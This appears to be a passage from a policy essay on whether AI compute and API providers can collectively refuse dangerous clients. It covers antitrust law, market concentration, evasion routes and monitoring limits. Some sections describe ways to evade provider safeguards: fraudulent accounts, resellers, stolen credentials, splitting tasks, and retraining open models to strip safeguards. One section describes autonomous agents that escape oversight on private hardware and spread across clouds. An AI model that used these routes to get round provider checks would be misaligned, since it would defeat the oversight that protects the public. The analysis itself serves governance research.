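The network could also threaten to expel members that cut prices, but with these numbers the threat deters a member only when the chance of being caught is above two-thirds, and a secret discount may well go unnoticed. A deal with Young Guns is harder to hide because it needs an arbitrator, and the network can stop employing arbitrators who take such work. Cowen and Sutter add that Able may not want such a deal, since its clients could leave for a member that refuses to make one. They concede that members would be reluctant to expel one another over prices and that several might break a price agreement at once. Barry, Hatfield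 and colleagues, however, argue that there is more scope for collusion than economists usually allow in industries where competitors must also work together, because firms can refuse to work with one that undercuts them.

A network could also dictate its members' rules. Suppose one agency lets its clients use drugs and all the others forbid it. If a two-thirds vote is enough to expel a member, the others can threaten to expel the permissive agency unless it bans drugs too.

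Cowen and Sutter's best historical example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to make football less violent. An organisation able to enforce safety rules could also enforce other rules, and in 1952 the NCAA approved penalties for colleges that paid their players. A rival association did little to weaken it. The limits on pay loosened mainly after players sued under antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled against some of the limits in 2021, and a settlement that a judge approved in June 2025 allows colleges to pay athletes directly.

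Caplan and Stringham offer credit cards as an example of a network industry with vigorous competition, but the industry's history supports both sides. Thousands of banks issued Visa and Mastercard cards and competed for the same customers. But the two networks also threatened to expel member banks that issued American Express or Discover cards, which was very close to what the agencies did to Young Guns. The Justice Department sued, and the courts struck down the rules, with the final appeal ruling in 2003. Caplan had suspected that fear of antitrust suits explained some of the competition among Visa's banks.

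### Whether AI providers need one another

Cowen's argument depends on firms needing other firms to respect their decisions in order to serve their customers. Compute and API providers don't need this, since a hotel that rents from AWS gets the same service whether or not Google respects AWS's decisions. Some providers do rely on each other as suppliers, as AWS and Anthropic do, but they arrange this in pairs, much as Friedman expected protection agencies to do.

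Caplan suggested several features that make a network strong enough to enforce an altruistic boycott. He thought defence agencies would score low on nearly all of them, partly because most crime is local. Current AI providers score low too, but a compulsory shared blacklist of clients would raise several of their scores.

| Feature of a strong network | AI providers now | With a shared blacklist |
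|---|---|---|
| Firms deal constantly with all their rivals | Rarely, except as suppliers | Every provider checks the others' findings |
| Dealings are small and frequent | Supply deals are few and large | Many small, routine checks |
| The network owns something its members need | Very little | The list and the evidence behind it |
| Members designed the terms of cooperation | Each company writes its own policy | Joint rules on evidence and appeals |
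| Members have little business outside the network | Almost all their business is outside it | Still true, unless customers, insurers or a law insist on membership |
| Members can easily spot a breach | Published prices are visible, but private discounts are not | Easy if a banned client uses its own name, hard if it doesn't |

The row about outside business matters most, because expulsion from the list could ruin a provider if large customers bought only from members, but would hardly hurt it if it could still sell to everyone.

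Caplan's reassurance also works less well for AI. Every provider wants to refuse a client who pays with stolen cards, because he costs the provider money. But refusing a profitable client who defrauds pensioners is an altruistic boycott in Caplan's sense, like refusing to deal with Young Guns, and it won't last without an outside penalty.

In the example of the client worth $2 million, a provider that broke the joint refusal would be $1.775 million a year better off, even after bearing its share of the extra harm. The threat of losing membership would deter this only if membership were worth more than that to each provider, even if the others always caught cheating. But the same threat could stop a provider from hosting a start-up's cheaper model if the hosting were worth only $1 million a year. A network too weak to block the start-up would also be too weak to protect the pensioners, so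 Cowen's dilemma applies again in the cases where outsiders most need help.

The providers would not necessarily abuse the list, but the risk that they could strengthens the case for Dean Ball's suggestion that a non-profit might run one. An organisation that sells no AI would gain nothing by excluding a start-up. However, it would still need money and information from the large providers, which would give them some influence over it.

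A warning system is much less dangerous than a binding list because a company that receives a warning can still make its own decision about the client. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Friedman's pairs of agencies could have shared similar information without anyone calling them a cartel.

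A common safety standard could keep out newcomers even if nobody refused to deal with them. Suppose every provider must pay $5 million a year for audits. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 25% for one with sales of $20 million. The audits may be worth having, but the large company has an extra reason to vote for them, because they burden its smaller rivals more. A standard that varied the checks with the risk of the service would hurt small providers less than a flat requirement.

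### What antitrust law allows

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Hanson (2000) agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers and with Caplan that the network might be weak. But he thought a successful cartel of agencies would do so much harm that even a small chance of it would put most people off. As a compromise, he suggested letting private firms make and enforce law while a central government handled only national defence and antitrust. He admitted that such a government might not stay so small, and hoped that public opinion would restrain it.

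AI providers already work under something like Hanson's arrangement, since private companies write the usage policies and antitrust authorities oversee those companies. But the antitrust law that can break up a cartel can also stop providers from jointly refusing to serve dangerous clients.

In the United States, a company acting alone may usually refuse any client, even after reading that a competitor has banned the same one. The legal risk arises when companies agree to refuse a client, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and victims can sue for three times their losses. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal and judge others by their effects. In 1998 the Supreme Court repeated that some group boycotts are automatically illegal, but only when they involve agreements between direct competitors. It had already held in 1985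 that expelling a firm from a buying cooperative was not automatically illegal unless the group had market power or controlled something the firm needed to compete. The largest cloud companies might well meet one of those conditions if they shared a blacklist.

Good motives are a weak defence to an antitrust charge. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against dressmakers who boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the dressmakers said the copying was itself wrongful. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and said in effect that the engineers should take that argument to Congress.

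Fair procedure helps somewhat more. In 1963 the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to disconnect their direct telephone links to two Texas securities dealers and would not tell the dealers why. The exchange lost because it had given the dealers no notice or hearing, even though federal law required it to police its members. AI providers have no comparable legal duty to police one another, so their position is probably weaker. At a minimum, a blacklist without stated reasons or a way to appeal would be legally risky.

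Agreements to slow development are legally risky too, since competitors are supposed to compete on new products as well as on price. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Both cases concerned delays that made the public worse off. AI companies that paused a dangerous training run together would have a much more sympathetic justification, but the engineers' case suggests that an American court might refuse to consider it.

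European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if its benefits outweigh the harm, the restriction is necessary, enough competition remains and consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, written with environmental agreements in mind, benefits to society count only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the consumers in the market concerned. An agreement that raised the price of AI services to protect people who don't use them could therefore have difficulty qualifying.

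American companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines. Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a general antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements. Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan before they begin. They may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, which is the safer option for a pause or a binding blacklist because American antitrust law protects joint lobbying even if the proposed law would hurt their competitors.

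### Card companies and the online game shops

Antitrust law helps less when a few companies reach similar results without agreeing to. Cato Unbound's *How Private Governance Made the Modern World Possible* (2015) approvingly describes a card network as a club that keeps people honest by expelling merchants who overcharge and customers who don't pay. In the summer of 2025, card companies' rules also affected shops that sold lawful products at the right price.

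Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women, had objected that spring to *No Mercy*, a game built around rape and incest. On 11 July it published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop processing payments for shops that sold such games. The letter named Steam, the largest computer game shop, owned by the American company Valve, and itch.io, a smaller one popular with independent developers.

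Within a week Steam had a new rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks, banks or internet network providers. Steam removed many adult games, a large number of them about incest. Itch.io went much further, hiding all its adult material from search and browsing on 23 and 24 July while it checked what its payment companies would accept. This reportedly affected more than 20,000 works. Many had nothing to do with rape or incest, and their developers had no warning. Itch.io said it had to act quickly to keep its ability to take payments.

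Players responded with petitions and a phone campaign directed at the card companies. On 31 July itch.io began relisting free adult works, but kept paid ones hidden while it looked for a processor that would handle them. Stripe, one of itch.io's payment companies, said its banking partners prevented it from supporting material designed for sexual gratification.

The next day Mastercard denied having reviewed any game or required any restrictions, and said that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve answered that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, despite Valve's request. The processors had passed on the pressure, and when Valve told them its policy was to sell legal games, they rejected this and cited a Mastercard rule. The rule covers illegal transactions and any others that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, thinks may damage its goodwill. Valve also disclosed that in early July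 a bank that handled PayPal payments in some currencies had stopped processing all Steam purchases, whatever the game.

On 7 August President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", directing bank regulators to stop using reputational risk as a reason to discourage lawful business. The order targeted banks and their supervisors and left Mastercard's rule in place.

None of this shows that Visa and Mastercard colluded. A shop that cannot survive without card payments will follow a vague rule cautiously, and the processors between the shop and the network have their own reasons to be cautious. Two networks with similar rules can therefore produce nearly the same result as a cartel, without any agreement to challenge in court. AI services depend on a similar chain of companies. If a model maker had a vague rule about reputational harm, a cloud company might enforce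 it strictly against the hotel-software firm, and the model maker and cloud company could each truthfully say that the other had made part of the decision.

The episode also complicates the claim that providers ignore people who are not their clients. Collective Shout had no special contract with Mastercard, but it got much of what it asked for because it could embarrass companies that cared about their brands. Nobody had consulted the developers whose games disappeared from itch.io's search pages, most of whom also had no contract with Mastercard.

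## How concentrated the supply is, and where a refused client can go

Mastercard's rule mattered to Steam because an online shop has few other ways to take its customers' money. A cloud or API provider has similar power over a client only if the client can't get a similar service elsewhere. Market shares are a reasonable starting point for judging this, though they describe what most clients do, and a usage rule has to work against the few who will go to some trouble to get around it.

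### Shares at each layer

The best estimates of who makes and owns AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip first sold in 2022, so that it can add up different makes. Its ownership figures combine company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports the latest figures for business spending on cloud infrastructure, compiled by the market research firm Synergy Research Group.

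Market share data is poorest for paid access to models, and no competition authority appears to publish shares for it. The most quoted figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers in late 2025. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which came first in its survey, so the result deserves some suspicion.

| Layer | Largest shares | What the figure measures | Date | Who counted |
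|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia over 60%, with Google and Amazon making much of the rest | Computing capacity of chips from all major designers | January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Google about 25%; Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together 71%; Chinese companies about 5% | Computing capacity in H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud infrastructure | AWS 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Alibaba 4%, Oracle 4% | Business spending worldwide | July to September 2026 | Synergy, reported by Haranas |
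| Paid model access | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | Business spending on language models, from a US survey | Late 2025 | Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic |

Ordinary buyers depend on Nvidia more than its 60% share suggests, because Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres. But TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Google now sells its chips to other data-centre operators, and that these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue.

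The five largest owners of computing power increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, but more recently Nvidia's chips have been spreading to more owners, even though the largest companies still buy more of them than ever. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), $47.5 billion of it came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Their share of Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from about 31% to 44% in that year.

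The one recent company figure on model access comes from Google. Its chief executive said that its model APIs handle almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). That is more than four times the volume a year earlier. Google's share of model access can't be calculated without the same figure for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The concentration index

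Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, which have the most influence over prices.

For cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the squared market shares of the three leaders sum to 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293. Alibaba and Oracle add 16 each, SpaceX adds 9, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce add 4 each. Twelve companies with about 1% each bring the total to 1,358. The remaining 10% of the market belongs to firms too small to change the total much.

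The American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800. This threshold comes from their 2023 merger guidelines, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still cited this autumn. Cloud infrastructure is well below the threshold, and is about as concentrated as a market with seven equal firms. A year earlier, the three leaders alone contributed 1,410 to the index, but concentration has since fallen as Google gained market share and AWS lost it.

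The concentration index depends on how the market is defined. Chinese providers hold about 10% of the worldwide market, and many Western clients wouldn't consider them. Excluding them raises the index to about 1,650. Synergy also counts all cloud services, and AI services make up only about a third of that spending, so the index for AI alone could be quite different. In the United Kingdom, AWS and Microsoft each have at least 30% of the market and together contribute at least 1,800 points to the index.

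Other layers are more concentrated. Nvidia's share of the chip market alone contributes at least 3,600 to the index, twice the American threshold. Menlo's figures for model access give about 2,770, if they are accurate. If the three largest cloud companies formed the kind of cartel Cowen feared and agreed on every refusal, they would count as a single supplier with 61% of cloud spending, raising the cloud index to nearly 3,800.

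But the index is designed to predict prices and is a poor guide to refusals. A firm with 1% of a market can do little to lower prices overall, but it can still serve one banned client. Suppose each provider independently has a 90% chance of refusing a certain client. The chance that all of them refuse is 73% with three providers and 12% with twenty, even if seventeen of the twenty are tiny.

Spending with providers outside the big three has also grown a lot. The big three had 61% of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and they have the same share now, but the market has grown from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion. Clients therefore spend about $65 billion a quarter with other providers, nearly as much as they spent on the whole market three years ago.

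### Why honest clients rarely switch

Competition authorities have studied how easily cloud customers can leave, because customers who can't leave are easy to overcharge. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in its final decision that AWS and Microsoft each took between 30% and 40% of British customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year.

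The CMA gave several reasons. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out. Their services also differ, so a customer who leaves must rewrite software and retrain staff. Microsoft also charges more for some of its widely used software when a customer runs it on a competitor's cloud. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the CMA resolved the cloud investigation in the first half of 2026 and opened a new one into Microsoft's software licensing.

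The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, addresses some of the same obstacles. It lets customers leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice and bans switching charges from January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether AWS and Microsoft's cloud should face the stricter duties of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. It expected the examination to take about a year.

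These switching costs give a refusal more force, but mainly against the wrong clients. Our hotel-software firm might have 50 terabytes of guest records on AWS and a program built around AWS's databases. Moving the records would cost $4,000 at eight cents a gigabyte, and paying two programmers to rebuild the system over three months might cost $60,000. The firm could go bankrupt before they finished. A fraudster who rents the same model has only a few pages of instructions and a list of addresses, and can move them to another provider in an afternoon.

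So we can infer little from the 1% of customers who switch each year about how often dangerous clients would move to another provider after a refusal. That figure mostly reflects how settled the honest clients are. It is a good argument for the appeals and notice periods that several proposals for regulating providers include, because a mistaken refusal most harms clients with a lot to move.

Clients can leave a model API more easily than other cloud services. A client sends text and receives text, so it can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and testing the results. This helps the hotel firm, but it also means that a ban by one API provider is only a small obstacle to a determined client.

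### Cloud companies that own part of the model makers

The layers in the table are less independent than they look, because companies in some layers have invested in companies in others. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Later funding will have changed these stakes, but the same few companies still appear at every layer.

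Both model companies also depend on the cloud companies for hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) adds estimates of how much computing the leading developers use to the ownership data.

The sales contracts also give the company that hosts a model a direct interest in keeping the client. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue when another company sold its models, and did not pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a client spent $100 this way, $80 went to the host. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue, then pays for the computing and gives the host a share.

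In a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of their partners' revenue and some say over their decisions, and that the model companies had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for the model companies to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them.

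The ties between cloud providers and model developers matter much less to an ordinary client than to a large model developer. Claude is available from Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft, and all four apply Anthropic's usage policy. But AWS doesn't share the traffic it retains with the model makers, so a client banned by one seller may be able to sign up with another, at least for a while. A large model developer's possible suppliers include several of its shareholders, who would lose money if they cut it off.

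### Moving to another provider

A client that loses its API account will probably try a competing model first. The large clouds all offer models from several makers, including open-weight models that anyone can download. The replacement only has to be good enough for the client's purpose, and dozens of models can write persuasive emails in good English.

A refused client could next try the smaller AI clouds, often called neoclouds. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in the two years to late 2025. CoreWeave now has about 2% of the worldwide market. TelecomTV also lists Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing companies. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit. A young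 company with debts and idle chips is an obvious place for a refused client to apply, and it may have too few assets for the threat of a lawsuit to make it careful.

The large companies have some influence over neoclouds. Microsoft rents chips from some neoclouds and then rents those chips to its own customers, while Meta is a customer of CoreWeave. A neocloud that gets most of its revenue from one or two such buyers might drop a small client to please them.

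The shortage of computing power also limits where a client can go, at least for now. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that his company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers use the new capacity almost as fast as it arrives. A refused client therefore has to wait for capacity elsewhere. The shortage also reduces the money a provider loses by refusing. The provider in the earlier example gave up $2 million a year by refusing a dangerous client, but it would have given up almost nothing if an honest client had been waiting to rent the same machines for the same profit. A glut of chips would give providers a much stronger financial reason to accept dangerous clients.

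Foreign clouds are a realistic choice for some clients. Alibaba has 4% of worldwide cloud spending, and Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and China's three large telephone companies have about 1% each. However, Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American owners, and the share has been falling. That is far more than fraudsters need, but a developer that needs an enormous cluster would compete for it with Chinese AI companies that are short of chips themselves. A client also has to accept Chinese rules on content and identity, which may not bother a criminal gang but would worry most Western businesses.

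### Using somebody else's account

A refused client can buy access from a reseller, a firm that holds its own account and passes customers' requests along. The provider sees the reseller's name and the combined traffic of many customers. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries addresses this problem, but it affects only resellers who ask for approval.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests, partly through services that resell access. That is an average of fewer than 700 requests per account, so closing any one account would hardly have slowed the operation. These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, but if they are roughly right, organised clients that it had already refused as a matter of policy still got a great deal of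 service from it.

A refused client can use stolen credentials to get access under a real customer's name. Microsoft sued a group that it said had collected customers' exposed passwords and keys, used them to enter its AI services, and sold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. Identity checks don't stop this, because the account belongs to a customer the provider has already checked. But the victim may notice a strange bill, and the theft is itself a crime, so this route is less dependable than opening an account with a careless provider. It makes most sense for a client who wants a model that no careless provider sells.

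### Running an open model

A client can avoid API providers by downloading an open-weight model. The best closed models are only slightly better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January, open models had been about four months behind on an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap was similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If that lag holds, a client refused access to today's best model can run something comparable in about four months. That delay can still be valuable. For example, if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a four-month head start protects careful companies that can use it to find and repair their own flaws within three months. The delay doesn't protect pensioners from fraud, because models from a year ago already write good emails.

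The cost of running a large model is modest, because a single server can hold it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills 500 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes, which leaves room to answer many requests at once.

| | Renting the server | Owning the server |
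|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | None | About $300,000 |
| Running cost per month | About $17,500 | About $1,200 for electricity |
| Who could still refuse | The company that rents out the chips | Almost nobody after the sale |

In this example, renting costs $3 an hour per chip. Buying costs $37,500 per chip, which is Epoch AI's figure of $25,000 plus 50% for the rest of the server. Each chip draws about 700 watts, a data centre needs roughly twice the power its chips draw, and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about a year and a half.

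If the server produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its requests and an email takes 500 tokens, it can write 7,200 emails an hour. The client who stole $100 from each of 50,000 pensioners could write to all of them in seven hours, for less than $170 in rent. If only one in a hundred recipients fell for it, the client would need to email five million people. That would take about a month and cost less than $17,000, which is under 0.4% of the $5 million stolen. A much smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer would probably be good enough.

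A client who rents the server still depends on a compute provider, but that provider normally can't read the emails. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews how much control remains in such cases, rating 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. He finds that 15 rest on technology that large commercial providers already sell. They work against users of low or middling ability when the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate if a capable state runs the model.

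Ansari adds that retraining an open model can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls outside the model, such as an account suspension, can remain in place. He also points out that developers can make up for a weaker model by using more computing on each answer, such as by having it try a problem many times. A refused client with money may therefore not have to wait the full four months.

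His ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second reviewer checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The ratings also cover only the major commercial providers. Enforcement is harder on private hardware, where there is no provider to install these controls.

### Agents with hardware or money of their own

Cowen and Pearson concede that some untethered agents could escape their scheme. According to Broughel, they acknowledge that an agent might use private hardware, stolen credentials or its own cryptocurrency. The essay also notes that thousands of hobbyists already run open-source agents at home.

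Private hardware is the largest of these gaps, because an agent running on a machine whose owner has died needs no cloud or API provider and can continue until the electricity is cut off. Cryptocurrency lets an agent pay without a bank that could freeze its account, but the agent still has to find a company that will accept the money and rent it a machine. Stolen credentials work only until somebody notices the theft.

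Running costs limit the agents more reliably than refusals do. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball describes the need to pay for computing as the only natural limit on how many copies of themselves such agents could make. An agent renting the whole server in our example would have to earn $576 a day to pay for it. Ball expects agents to compete for odd jobs online until the work pays barely enough to keep them running, and he thinks crime will often pay better.

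He also expects groups of agents to spread over dozens of clouds. If 500 agents were divided equally among 50 clouds, a provider that removed all ten of its agents would reduce the group by 2%. The other 49 providers would need a way to learn what the first had found, which Ball's proposed register is meant to provide.

### Who could actually be stopped

Nobody has measured where AI clients go when a provider refuses them, so the estimates below are rough judgements based on the prices and shares above. Another reader of the same evidence could reasonably put most of them 10 or 20 percentage points higher or lower. "The leading companies" means the five largest owners of computing power and the three leading model makers.

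| Client | Easiest way out | Diversion if one provider refuses | Diversion if all the leading companies refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster writing emails | A small open model on an ordinary computer | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Hotel-software firm banned by mistake | Another API | 90% | 70% |
| Attacker who needs the best closed model | Another model maker, a reseller or a stolen account | 70% | 40%, until open models catch up |
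| Developer renting 40,000 chips for three months | Another large cloud or a neocloud | 80% | 40% |
| Developer who needs 500,000 chips together | One of a handful of owners | 30% | Under 10% |

In the example of the client worth $2 million, diversion fell from 80% to 10% when all the main providers refused together. The drop to 10% now looks too optimistic for most clients. A joint refusal would have almost no effect on the fraudster and would hurt the hotel firm more.

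A rich developer refused by the largest providers would have a fair chance of finding a willing supplier. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total of about 20 million. Owners outside the five largest companies and China have about 24% of the total, or 4.8 million, enough for 120 clusters of 40,000 chips. A cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in 85 days, and renting it for that long would cost roughly $245 million at $3 per chip-hour. Many of those chips are busy or scattered, but Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, which leaves a lot of capacity that a new customer could bid for.

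A cluster of 500,000 chips would take more than a tenth of all the chips outside the five companies and China, and they would have to be in one place or in a few places linked by very fast connections. Buying the chips alone would cost $12.5 billion. Very few companies could supply such a cluster quietly, and all of them would know who the client was.

Chip making is the most concentrated layer. Nvidia dominates chip design, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. But a chip maker cannot control the millions of chips it has already sold. Even governments struggle to control where chips go. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. That would be enough for more than 12,000 of the servers in our example.

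Model access may be nearly as concentrated. API providers could probably keep the newest abilities from many dangerous clients for a few months, but those clients could still get the abilities that open models already have.

Ownership of very large clusters is therefore the only layer concentrated enough to constrain a determined client for long, and only if that client is a developer who needs such a cluster. Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to do the refusing, but together they own large stakes in the developers most likely to ask. Nobody could refuse Google or Meta, because they train on their own machines.

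## Whether providers can tell which clients break the rules

A provider has to identify dangerous clients before it can refuse them. This is easy when a developer wants 500,000 chips, because every company that could supply them would know the developer's name. But most clients are one account among millions, and what a provider can learn about them depends on the layer at which it works.

### What each layer sees

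Suppose the fraudster who writes to pensioners rents a server and runs an open model on it. The compute provider has his billing details and can measure how he uses the chips, but the activity of eight busy chips looks much the same whether the model is writing fraudulent emails or replies to hotel guests. If he uses an API instead, the provider sees every email. For billing, it also counts the tokens in each request and answer, including those the model generates while working out the answer.

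| | Compute provider | API provider | API provider with a zero-retention contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Yes, if the details are genuine | Yes, if the details are genuine | Yes, if the details are genuine |
| How much the client uses | Chips, hours and data traffic | Requests and tokens | Requests and tokens |
| What the client asks and receives | Normally not | Yes, often for weeks | Only while answering |
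| Who the final user is | Rarely | Not if a reseller passes on the requests | Not if a reseller passes on the requests |
| What the client does with the answer | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

The limit in the last row applies even to a provider that reads everything. A polite reminder about an unpaid invoice is fraud if the invoice doesn't exist, and the API provider has no way to check whether it does.

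Storing requests helps providers detect misuse because a single request rarely reveals much, but forty questions about the same hospital's computers over three weeks might. Ansari, who based his ratings on the published documentation of four large vendors, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps them for 90 days as standard, and for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Fable and Mythos.

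### How encryption and contracts narrow the view

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on its way across a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. A cloud company that controls the machine could in principle read it at that point. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a sealed area of the chip that the machine's owner can't look into. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program running there.

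Google and AWS already sell machines with such sealed areas, and Nvidia builds them into some of its AI chips. Ansari says none of the four vendors offers the feature through its model API, and he thinks adding it would take them two to three years. He attributes the gap to product decisions, since the technology exists. For now, API providers can read what their clients send, but a client who runs an open model on a sealed machine could hide the text from the company that owns the machine.

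The same technology could also help with enforcement, because a sealed chip could prove which model it was running without revealing anybody's requests. This would expose a client who had secretly retrained a model to remove its safeguards, but not one who used an unaltered model to write scam emails.

Zero-retention contracts also limit what an API provider can detect. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want a provider that keeps nothing. A filter can still block an obviously dangerous request when it arrives, but if a client spreads its questions over a month, the provider can't go back and read them together. OpenAI offers such contracts, and clients can also get its approval for a milder version that keeps their content out of the monitoring logs.

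*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests a compromise in which software would check the traffic of a chosen group of clients and keep a log only when a very precise classifier detected a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. This would protect most clients' privacy, but investigators would see only what the classifier had recognised. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable for clients who rent hardware to run their own models.

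### Why small requests are harder to judge than a training run

A provider might have a few dozen clients as large as the one in the KYC example, so it can call each of them to ask what the chips are for, but too many people send questions to models for a provider to check on them all this way.

Inference, the running of a finished model, is also harder to detect than a large training run. Goemans and colleagues consider looking for unusual surges in computing, which might reveal someone using a model to search code for security flaws. They aren't sure that such a search uses enough computing to stand out, or that it will in the future. Ansari adds that better methods keep reducing the computing a task needs, so an alarm set at today's level will miss the same activity later. Some networks split a single request among machines in several countries, so the owner of any one machine sees only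 part of the job.

A client can also divide the work among accounts. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using 5,400 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, with more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. Beijing calls Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies unfounded. If the numbers are right, each account averaged about 46 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

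Clients can hide misuse by dividing up a task, even within one account. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-backed group that used the company's coding tool for spying in 2025 broke its attacks into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Ansari considers 13 of his 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state. He also points out that reading individual requests is legally closer to monitoring people's communications than to checking financial reports, and that it is unsettled how much of it privacy law allows.

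Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising in combination. A warning from a classifier and a surge in computing might together justify reading a client's logs, unless the provider had verified that the client did this kind of work for a living. But they say nobody has yet studied in depth whether monitoring at the cloud level is feasible. Neither paper tests a detector on real traffic, and several people who wrote the second paper work for a company that sells cloud services and might have to pay for the monitoring. Their doubts deserve attention because they know the business, but they also have a stake in the question.

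### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate detector can flag mostly honest clients. Suppose an API provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts are malicious, so banning them all would remove more than ten honest clients for every malicious one.

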